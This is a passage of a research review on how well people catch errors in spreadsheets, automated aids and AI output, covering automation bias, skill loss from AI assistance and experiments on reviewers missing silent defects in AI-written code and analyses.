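Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 undergraduates to inspect a spreadsheet in which he had planted eight errors, and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. Panko later combined the results of eight laboratory experiments with a total of 982 participants, and the catch rate was again 63%. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, had 113 business students search for eight errors in spreadsheets with different layouts, and the students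 found only about half.

Panko's students worked under favourable conditions. They knew that they were looking for errors, had the spreadsheet in front of them, and had nothing else to do. To catch an error, a reviewer has to check the result, look in the right place, and recognise the error. The students were certain to do the first and had every opportunity to do the second, so the 63% mostly measures how often people recognise an error when they have the evidence. If an ordinary reviewer checks 60% of results and looks in the right place half the time, a recognition rate of 63% means she catches 19% of errors. If reviewers in an office were found to catch 19% of an AI's errors, it would therefore be a mistake to blame AI for the difference from Panko's 63%.

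Panko then had the students inspect the spreadsheet again in groups of three, and the catch rate rose to 83%. If each person had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, a group of three would find it 95% of the time. The groups fell short of that, which suggests that some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find. A second reviewer is therefore worth having, but helps less than if reviewers missed errors independently.

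People also make errors when they build spreadsheets themselves. Panko tallied 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone, and found errors in 3.9% of cells on average. At that rate, a sheet of 100 cells has about four errors, and a reviewer who catches 63% of them leaves between one and two. If an AI made only two errors in the same sheet, about as many would remain even if the reviewer caught just a third of them.

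All of these inspectors were reviewing a spreadsheet that someone else had built, so the experiments can't show whether the builder would have caught more errors, which is the comparison that matters most for delegation. The builder might catch more because she knows the data, or fewer because the misunderstanding that led her to write a bad formula would also make it look right when she checked it.

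### Watching the instruments with and without an aid

Unlike LaCour and colleagues, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared how people handled the same events with and without an automated aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a certain point on the map, they had to press the right button. There were 100 such events over eight flights.

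Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students who used the aid showed automation bias in the strict sense. They missed 41% of the six events that the aid did not flag, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

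The students without the aid outperformed those with it on the events the aid did not flag, but not in the experiment as a whole. The journal article's abstract omits this distinction. Readers can work out where each group gained and lost from the averages in Skitka's report.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
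| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid earned the students about 11 extra correct responses when it worked and cost them about 6 when it didn't. If they had gone on behaving in the same way, it would have had to fail on about 20% of events, instead of 12%, before they were better off without it. This arithmetic treats all events as equal, which they seldom are. A pilot who reports every waypoint on time and misses an engine fire has not had a good flight. (Skitka also scored the silent events leniently, since pressing any button counted as noticing, so the table flatters both groups a little on that row.)

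The students relied on the aid even though they did not think it was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, fewer than the 94% it actually announced.

This happens to pilots as well as students. *Aviation Today* (2000) described a trial with pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would confirm an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with a paper one.

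In a follow-up by Skitka with 144 students, those who flew in pairs made just as many errors of both kinds as those who flew alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference. When the experimenters explained beforehand how people come to rely too much on such aids, students followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after the usual training. But they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to report. A plausible explanation is that an instruction gives people something to check, while nothing prompts them to check when the aid is silent. An analyst is in the same position when an AI fails to mention that two orders had no amount.

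How far this applies to a desk job depends on how busy the person is. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, both experts and novices become complacent about an automated system when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice doesn't prevent this. Skitka's students had a competing task, since they had to handle a joystick the whole time. An analyst with one report and a free hour may well do better than they did, but one who is supervising four agents and answering email has much the same problem.

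### Taking over when the automation fails

Bainbridge predicted that operators who only watch a machine would lose track of what it is doing and struggle to step in, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, helped people and then failed. They measured situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on at that moment. When automation had lowered it, people took longer to decide after the system failed. People who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is that people process information passively when a system does the work, which is similar to one explanation of the generation effect.

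The harm reported in the experiment is lost time, and an analyst usually has more time than an operator does. So the experiment is better evidence that people who delegate know less about the current state of things than it is evidence that their final answers are worse.

Later work suggests that the effect of handing work to a computer depends on which part is handed over, not only on how much. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people ran a simulated control task in which the computer took over different parts of the job. When nothing went wrong, they performed best if the computer carried out the actions, but those who had handed over the actions recovered less well after a failure. When the computer chose between the options instead, people had a lighter workload and were more aware of the situation, perhaps because they had attention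 to spare. An analyst might likewise lose more by handing over routine data handling, the part she most wants to delegate, than by asking an AI which test to run.

Taking over also requires knowing that something has failed. When a system stops working, its operator has to act, even if slowly, but nothing prompts an analyst to act when a result is wrong and no warning appears.

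## Experiments on what people understand after AI has done the work

When no warning appears, an analyst can doubt a result only if she knows enough about the work behind it. Several experiments have tested what people know, or can do alone, after working with AI. Almost all tested a method or a skill, such as using a programming library or subtracting fractions. None tested how well people knew the data, so the experiments can show only whether people who delegate understand the steps less well.

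### Learning a programming library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks in Trio, an add-on to the programming language Python that lets a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half, picked at random, had a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o and could write correct code for both tasks. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

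The programmers who had used AI scored about 50% on the quiz, and the others about 67%. Because there were so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to nearly 30 points, by a standard approximation. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. That matters for review, which depends on finding errors, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

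AI didn't save much time either. The average times with and without AI were too close to tell apart, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. However, everyone who had the assistant finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin think that the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three, compared with one for those with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, and people could not fix them without learning the ideas that the quiz tested. This explanation fits the large gap on debugging questions, but Shen and Tamkin didn't test it by varying the number of errors.

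If this explanation is right, the benefit may not carry over fully to data analysis, because the programmers learned from visible errors. A silent error, such as the shop's 32.80, usually goes unnoticed, so people learn nothing from it even if they wrote the formula themselves.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Individual results in the AI group varied widely around the average. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers by how they had used the assistant.

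| What the programmer did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then let AI take over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI debug or verify the code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
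| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who asked for explanations or asked about concepts scored about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. The two with the highest scores had delegated the code as completely as the four who scored 39%, but then spent a few more minutes asking the assistant how the code worked. The lowest scores came from people who kept asking the AI to check and repair their code, which can look like careful work. Copying the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it but didn't lead to higher scores.

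These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. So the table suggests what to try, but doesn't show that someone who delegates everything would score 86% if she also asked questions.

All the programmers who delegated had correct code, which is what beginners need for the worked-example effect, but they had little reason to study it. Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to finish as fast as possible. Afterwards, some people in the AI group wrote that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to the details. Many analysts work under the same pressure, so the instruction makes the experiment more realistic, but the result might be different in a workplace that gives people time to learn.

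Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because writing a question for a chatbot at least requires thinking about what to ask. That seems likely for people who accept whatever an agent delivers, but it is less clear for those who use the time saved to question the agent about the result.

### Consultants doing data science

In March and April 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a larger trial with tasks closer to data analysis, reported in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. They gave data-science tasks to consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), most of whom had never coded or knew only the basics. Half received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and brief training in using it. The others were trained to use resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant was given two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each, and 487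 people handed in both. For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI. Several of the researchers worked for BCG and one for OpenAI.

In the coding task, consultants wrote Python code to clean and merge two sales files and find the five customers with the highest average in a certain period. In the statistics task, they had to validate output from ChatGPT, including a faulty plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage. They also interpreted charts and worked out probabilities. In the prediction task, they used past football results to estimate how predictable each match was.

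| Task | Points below the data scientists, without ChatGPT | Points below, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 |

ChatGPT raised scores by 49, 20 and about 17 points. It also saved about 9 minutes on the coding task and 14 on the prediction task. The consultants could not have got these large benefits by handing it the whole task, because the researchers had chosen tasks that GPT-4 got wrong on its own.

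However, the coding score counts correct steps, and a mostly correct analysis can still give a wrong answer. Of the 167 consultants who submitted the coding task with ChatGPT, only five named all five customers correctly. The other 162 gave a wrong or unfinished list, even though they had done most of the steps properly. Nobody without ChatGPT named all five, so the tool still helped.

After the tasks, all the consultants answered five questions without ChatGPT, including how to filter rows in Python and the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. Depending on the question, the consultants who had used ChatGPT scored between 7.5 points lower and 5 points higher than the others. None of these differences was statistically clear, and their average was almost exactly zero.

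Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it. The trial supports that comparison, because people who did almost as well as data scientists on the coding task knew no more than those who had barely started it.

But the trial doesn't show that people who delegate learn less than they would have by doing the work themselves. In *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, a report on the trial for managers, Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) add that people who had done the coding task scored the same as people who had not. Ninety minutes of coding, even without ChatGPT, taught them nothing that showed in their scores. If the control group learned nothing, the people who used ChatGPT missed no learning. A question about coin tosses was also unlikely to measure what someone had learned from merging sales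 files.

Sack and colleagues did not tell participants about the test, and suggest that people might have learned more if they had a reason to. Analysts who delegate a report rarely expect to be tested on it, so this trial is closer to ordinary work than the balance-sheet experiments, in which the accounting students knew that a memory test was coming.

Using ChatGPT also made the consultants worse at judging what it could do. Afterwards, Wiles and colleagues asked them how likely it was to solve various problems, including four that it almost never got right, such as choosing the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. Consultants who had not used ChatGPT in the trial gave it a 65% to 75% chance of solving these four, and those who had used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher. Someone who overrates a tool in this way has less reason to check its work, although the consultants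 who began the trial overconfident still gained a great deal from using it.

The models in these experiments are old, but this matters more for the scores people got with AI than for what they learned. Shen and Tamkin's assistant could already write all the code that their tasks required. But in the BCG tasks, the consultants had to take part because of GPT-4's limits. A current agent could probably do the coding task alone, leaving a consultant with even less of the method to work through.

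### Working alone after a few minutes of help

The strongest evidence that AI help can leave people performing worse on their own comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In each experiment, some people worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked alone. The assistant already had the problems and solutions, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. The session took about 15 minutes.

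| Experiment | People | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a serious flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI who were poor at fractions could reach 3 by copying its answers. The rule excluded 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were poor at fractions and would have done badly on the final problems whether or not they had used AI.

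The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared. Liu and colleagues also gave the people working alone a sidebar with the solutions to those problems, and removed it when the other group lost the AI. This made it less likely that a sudden change on the screen explained the difference. Similar shares of each group then dropped out, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions.

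The evidence that people give up more is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, the largest and best controlled of those on fractions, the difference in skipped problems was 3 points and could easily be due to chance. The difference was clear in the reading experiment, where Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Pay did not depend on correct answers in any of the experiments, so participants lost no money by skipping a problem and could do it more easily than an analyst with a report due.

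In the second experiment, 61% of the participants who had AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Shen and Tamkin's programmers showed a similar pattern, and the groups here were larger and had similar pretest scores.

Even so, the people who chose each approach probably differed in other ways. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group, which had no AI, solved 77%. Neither group had AI help, so AI can't explain the difference. More capable or determined people may have chosen not to use the assistant, and three easy fractions might not have revealed that. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

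It is also unclear whether using AI did any harm beyond the practice people missed, because the experiments had no group that spent the same time resting. Those who worked alone had just solved up to 11 fraction problems and seen the right solution whenever they made a mistake. If a resting group did as badly as the people with AI, the cause would be lack of practice, which matters much less to people who already have the skill.

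Online experiments of this kind also depend on people following the rules. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help on the final problems. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and a stricter warning reduced this only to about a quarter. Hidden use of AI could make the measured effect larger or smaller than the true one, depending on which group did it more.

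Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether news items were real, first alone, then with a chatbot, and then alone on new items. Accuracy on those last items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* presents this as a decline since before the study, but both scores were measured just after people used the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. Tiredness or short-lived reliance on the chatbot may therefore explain much of the larger drop. The study also had no group that worked without AI for the month, so even the larger drop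 might come from harder items or fading interest. The study is weak evidence of lasting harm, but it also gives no sign that a month of correct AI advice taught people to judge the news better.

### When the AI leaves the decision to the person

People can learn from AI if they have to use what it tells them. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. For each fact, people answered one question to show what they already knew, a second with some form of help, and a third without help to show what they had learned.

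Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who goes from 50% of questions right at first to 67% at the end scores 0.34. Without AI, people who were told only whether their answers were right scored between 0.14 and 0.19 across the three main experiments. Those who also read an explanation after answering scored between 0.32 and 0.35.

In the first experiment, a simulated AI recommended a meal and explained why before people chose. They made better choices while they had this help, but their learning score of 0.21 was not clearly higher than that of people who were told only whether they were right. The people given recommendations had read the same explanations as those who learned the most, so having the answer apparently made it unnecessary to think about the reason.

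Asking people to decide first didn't solve the problem. In the second experiment, they chose a meal, saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, and could then change their minds. Their choices improved, but they scored only 0.12 for learning. This seems to conflict with Pyke and LeFevre's calculator experiment, in which briefly trying to remember the answer seemed to protect learning, though people in that experiment saw the same facts many times. An analyst who writes down a guess before opening the AI's report may catch more errors, but this experiment provides no evidence that she'll learn more from the report.

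In the third experiment, the AI gave only the explanation. It told people that avocados are a significant source of fat and left them to work out which meal to choose. They scored 0.34 for learning, against 0.14 for people who heard only whether they were right, and a repeat with new participants confirmed the advantage. While they had the help, they also chose better than people without AI, so in this case they learned without sacrificing good decisions.

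This is the best evidence that using AI need not reduce understanding, and it suggests a different way to delegate. An AI could tell the shop owner that two orders have no amount and that counting them as zeros lowers the average, instead of reporting that the average order is 32.80. She would then have to think about what a blank means in her shop and decide how to treat it.

However, the simulated AI was always right, so the experiment can't show what people learn from a wrong explanation, and they might learn the error just as well. The facts were also short, whereas an explanation of a long analysis takes effort to follow, and the final test came within minutes. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations than people who don't (0.39 against 0.26). A tool that withholds its conclusion may therefore help most the people who were already most likely to look into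 the details.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three assistants they had designed to make people think. One asked users to explain its answers in their own words. Another raised counterarguments and likely misconceptions, and the third gave hints instead of solutions. Each of the 85 participants, mostly students, used one of the four to learn about an academic concept and to solve a puzzle with coins and a balance scale. They then rated their understanding and answered a question that tested it.

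Users of the ordinary chatbot had the lowest scores on both tasks. On the puzzle, they averaged 1.4 points out of 4, and people who received hints scored more than one standard deviation higher. This was the only reliable difference in understanding between the ordinary chatbot and any other assistant. On the concept task, people who explained the answers back averaged 2.36 points out of 3, compared with 1.90 for the ordinary chatbot, but with about 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

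The self-ratings are informative even if the difference in scores on the concept task is due to chance. Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored less than two-thirds of the available points. Those who had to explain the answers back rated their understanding slightly lower, at 4.32. This looks like the illusion of explanatory depth that Messeri and Crockett warned about.

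But people sometimes notice that they have learned less. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI reported learning less, and they also scored lower on the quiz. This may be because programmers who paste in code know they haven't read it, whereas students who read a clear explanation have no similar sign that they've learned less. If so, analysts may be most likely to overrate their understanding when an AI gives them a well-written account of its steps.

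Everyone in the study by Eleftheriou and colleagues used some kind of AI, so the experiment can't show whether the ordinary chatbot left people worse off than working alone. The paper at one point mistakenly describes the ordinary chatbot's users as learning without AI support. The other three assistants also gave shorter answers and offered quizzes and summaries, so the hints may not be the only reason for the better puzzle scores.

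### The missing test of data familiarity

Gajos and Mamykina's experiments come closest to measuring knowledge of what is in the data, but they taught general facts about food, such as that avocados are fatty, which also apply to other meals. The equivalent for a data file would be knowing that card readers sometimes fail. That helps a person interpret the file, but she could know it without knowing that this file has two blanks.

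No experiment seems to have tested whether people who analyse a dataset by hand understand it better than people who leave the analysis to AI. A search of recent preprints found none, though one may exist in psychology or medical journals. Ma and colleagues scored participants' understanding in their employee-attrition study, but every participant used an AI agent.

The closest result is about people's memory of their own writing. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports a survey taken about three days after people completed two writing tasks. Those who were prompted to reflect during the first task recalled its topic 65% of the time, compared with 46% for those who were not. They also recalled the topic of the second task more often (54% against 38%), although they did that task without the prompts. The survey was voluntary, and the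 estimates are very imprecise. Still, many people could not recall what they had written about, so it is doubtful that they would remember the gaps in a table that an AI had cleaned for them.

*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember which ideas were theirs and which were an AI's. This could matter to an analyst who has to explain months later why a report left out two orders with blank entries. If she can't remember whether she or the AI decided to drop them, she may defend a choice that nobody thought about. But she can forget who made the decision and still remember that two orders had blanks.

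A simple experiment could directly test how well people know their data after AI has done the calculation. Researchers could give people a file of orders and have some add up the amounts by hand, some use a formula and some delegate the task to an AI. They could then close the file and ask how many orders it held, what a typical order was worth and whether any amounts were missing. The difference between the formula and AI groups would show how much less familiar people are with the data when they use AI instead of a formula.

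## Experiments on whether people notice errors in AI output

People who know little about a dataset may still catch an error in an analysis of it if they look in the right place. To measure how often people catch errors, researchers give them AI output containing errors the researchers already know about. Two experiments, one with marketing data and one with short programs, come close to an analyst's ordinary review. Others use a business case, logic puzzles and film trivia. These are further from data analysis, but several included a group that worked without AI, which makes the AI's effect clearer.

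### Marketing staff looking for flaws

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten people who worked in marketing or sales to find flaws in analyses by the AI model Llama 3.1. The analyses answered eight questions about 27 weeks of figures from an imaginary TV company, such as why sales had peaked on certain dates. None of the ten had worked as a programmer or data scientist. They read a plain-English account of the AI's method and results but never saw the code. Virk and Liu had checked that each account described the code faithfully.

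The conditions favoured careful review. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it, and the three who did best earned $6 on top of the $8 everyone received. Even so, only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some that Virk and Liu considered serious enough to cause a bad decision.

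One question was how much sales would rise above their average if the company chose the best price between 800 and 1,200 dollars. The AI predicted sales only at 1,000 dollars. That prediction may have been sound, but testing a single price can't show which price is best. If the company would sell more at 850 dollars, the AI's answer is too low, and a manager who relies on it will set the wrong price. Participants could spot this error without using statistics, by comparing the question with what the AI did, and five of the ten did.

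Virk and Liu suspected that readers missed the AI's decisions in long paragraphs, or couldn't think of what else the AI might have done. They ran a second survey with 18 people of similar background, this time splitting each account into separate steps. In half of the accounts each person read, they also listed two alternatives for each step.

| How the account presented the AI's method | Noticed the pricing flaw |
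|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps, each with two alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Steps plausibly help because a reader is less likely to skim past the single price when it has a line to itself. The alternatives may have drawn attention away from the price, because many were technical, which two participants complained about. But with nine or ten people per version, either difference could easily be due to chance. The second survey also used newly generated accounts, so the wording changed along with the layout.

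The pricing flaw was also the only one that became much easier to notice when people saw steps alone. On four of the other questions, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing alternatives may make people think harder in general, but they treat the evidence for this as early.

Participants found it easier to object to something the AI had done than to notice something it had left out. Most missed that its explanation of the sales peaks ignored the time of year, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales. The students in Skitka's study had similar trouble when their aid failed to report an event.

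Some of the missed flaws are debatable, however. In one task, the AI looked for the best mix of advertising and other factors but considered only levels that the company had already tried. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because spending more than ever before is an obvious strategy. All ten participants in the first survey missed this flaw. A statistician might defend the AI's choice, since past figures are weak evidence of what happens outside their range. Every analysis also contained at least one flaw, so the surveys can't show how often participants would have objected to a sound analysis, though some did raise mistaken objections.

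### Programmers and silent defects

Unlike the participants in Virk and Liu's surveys, who could only read about the AI's work, the 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) could read the code, change it and run it on their own examples. Each used an AI coding agent to write six short Python programs. Two were correct, two had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a silent defect that did not make them fail. The researchers told all the programmers that the tests covered only basic functions.

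Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. Several of these defects are common in data cleaning.

| What the program got wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Merged classes that ran back to back in the same room | 1 of 12 |
| Dropped members who attended more than one class when removing duplicate check-ins | 3 of 12 |
| Kept the first status reading for a machine instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
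| Kept the first waiting-list request in the file instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different labels | 6 of 12 |
| Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, and it isn't comparable with the 63% from Panko's spreadsheet inspections.

Participants dealt with the visible defects much more easily, but this is weak evidence of vigilance, because a comment beside the failed tests pointed out the problem and nobody could move on until the tests passed.

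After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the program met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which they had left a silent defect in place. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so it was almost no help in identifying which programs were still defective. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they fixed.

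They also spent longer on the programs they fixed, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for the ones they didn't. The 10.8 minutes include the work of fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers would catch more errors if they spent twice as long. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the most successes. People averaged 8.7 minutes on the program that merged classes, which only one of them fixed, and 6.1 on the one that ignored refunds.

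Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. If these results hold more widely, practice at delegating doesn't make someone a good reviewer, and reviewers still need to know how to do the work.

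### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what people did before they handed in each program with a silent defect.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
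| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

(People fixed the other two defects without a targeted test.)

Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 cases the check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. The billing program, which ignored refunds, shows why such checks often fail. The supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and even a seemingly careful test, such as entering a cancelled charge, would not reveal it. A reviewer had to find the mistake by reading the code, or enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero. To think of that test, she first had to ask what might go wrong with refunds.

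Even the right test wasn't always enough. In five cases, people produced output that exposed the defect and did not realise what it meant.

The figures fit the three-step account of catching an error. Programmers checked in 92% of cases, produced revealing evidence in 54% of those, and then recognised the defect in 86% of the cases with such evidence. These rates can be multiplied because they come from the same cases, and together they give a 42% chance of catching the defect. If everybody had checked, that chance would have risen only to 46%, and perfect recognition would have raised it to 49%. If everyone who checked had produced revealing evidence, and had recognised the defect as often as those who actually did produce it, the chance would have been 78%. Telling these programmers to check more would have achieved little, because they mostly lacked an idea of what to test.

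This weakness may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers could trace only what people typed, ran or asked, and reading code and thinking about it leave little trace. People who fixed a silent defect spent about 62% of their time not typing, compared with about 43% for those who missed it, and they probably spent some of that time reading.

### What a wrong answer costs

The marketing and programming studies can't show whether AI made people worse at anything, because nobody in them did the same work without it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) does make that comparison, in a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Of these, 373 worked on a business case in which they used a spreadsheet of a company's results and notes from interviews with its staff to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth.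 The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply gave it the instructions and files.

Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received guidance on how to use it. The gap between the two AI groups could be chance, but there is no sign that the guidance helped people notice when GPT-4 was wrong. Consultants without AI spent 38 minutes on the case, and the two AI groups spent about 7 and 11 minutes less.

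AI also made the wrong recommendations more convincing. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity and coherence on a ten-point scale. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3, and those with AI averaged about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher. A manager who judged recommendations by how well they were argued would have had less reason to question the wrong ones written with AI.

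The experiment measured only final answers, so it doesn't show how often consultants noticed GPT-4's errors. Some may have received a wrong recommendation from GPT-4 and rejected it, while others may never have asked it which brand to choose. The result also applies only to cases where the AI is wrong. GPT-4 improved the quality of work on the creative and analytical tasks that the other 385 consultants did.

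To measure both effects on the same task, researchers have to control when the AI is right. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

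People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the tempting wrong answer without any help. A better measure is the comparison with people who worked alone, who solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so a wrong chatbot lowered scores by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If it affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, it lowered scores on those by about 27 points.

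Deferring to the chatbot helped people on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of about 51%, compared with 45.8% when they worked alone. If people had used it in the same way, a chatbot that was right only about 36% of the time would have left them no worse off, and one that was right 90% of the time would have raised their score to about 67%. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, nevertheless concludes that the danger was deference to AI and not AI itself.

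People who had the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. As with the programmers, confidence poorly predicted whether a particular answer was right.

### Saying "I don't know"

A reviewer sometimes has to conclude that the available evidence isn't enough to answer a question. For example, if the shop's card reader failed and two of the ten order amounts are unknown, the owner can't work out the exact average of all ten. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to reach that conclusion. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were given six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could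 always decline to answer, and the AI was almost always wrong.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Among participants who weren't paid for correct answers, those with AI declined 1% of the time and those without it 35%. Across the unpaid conditions, people without AI got 27.5% of the answers right and people with it got 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

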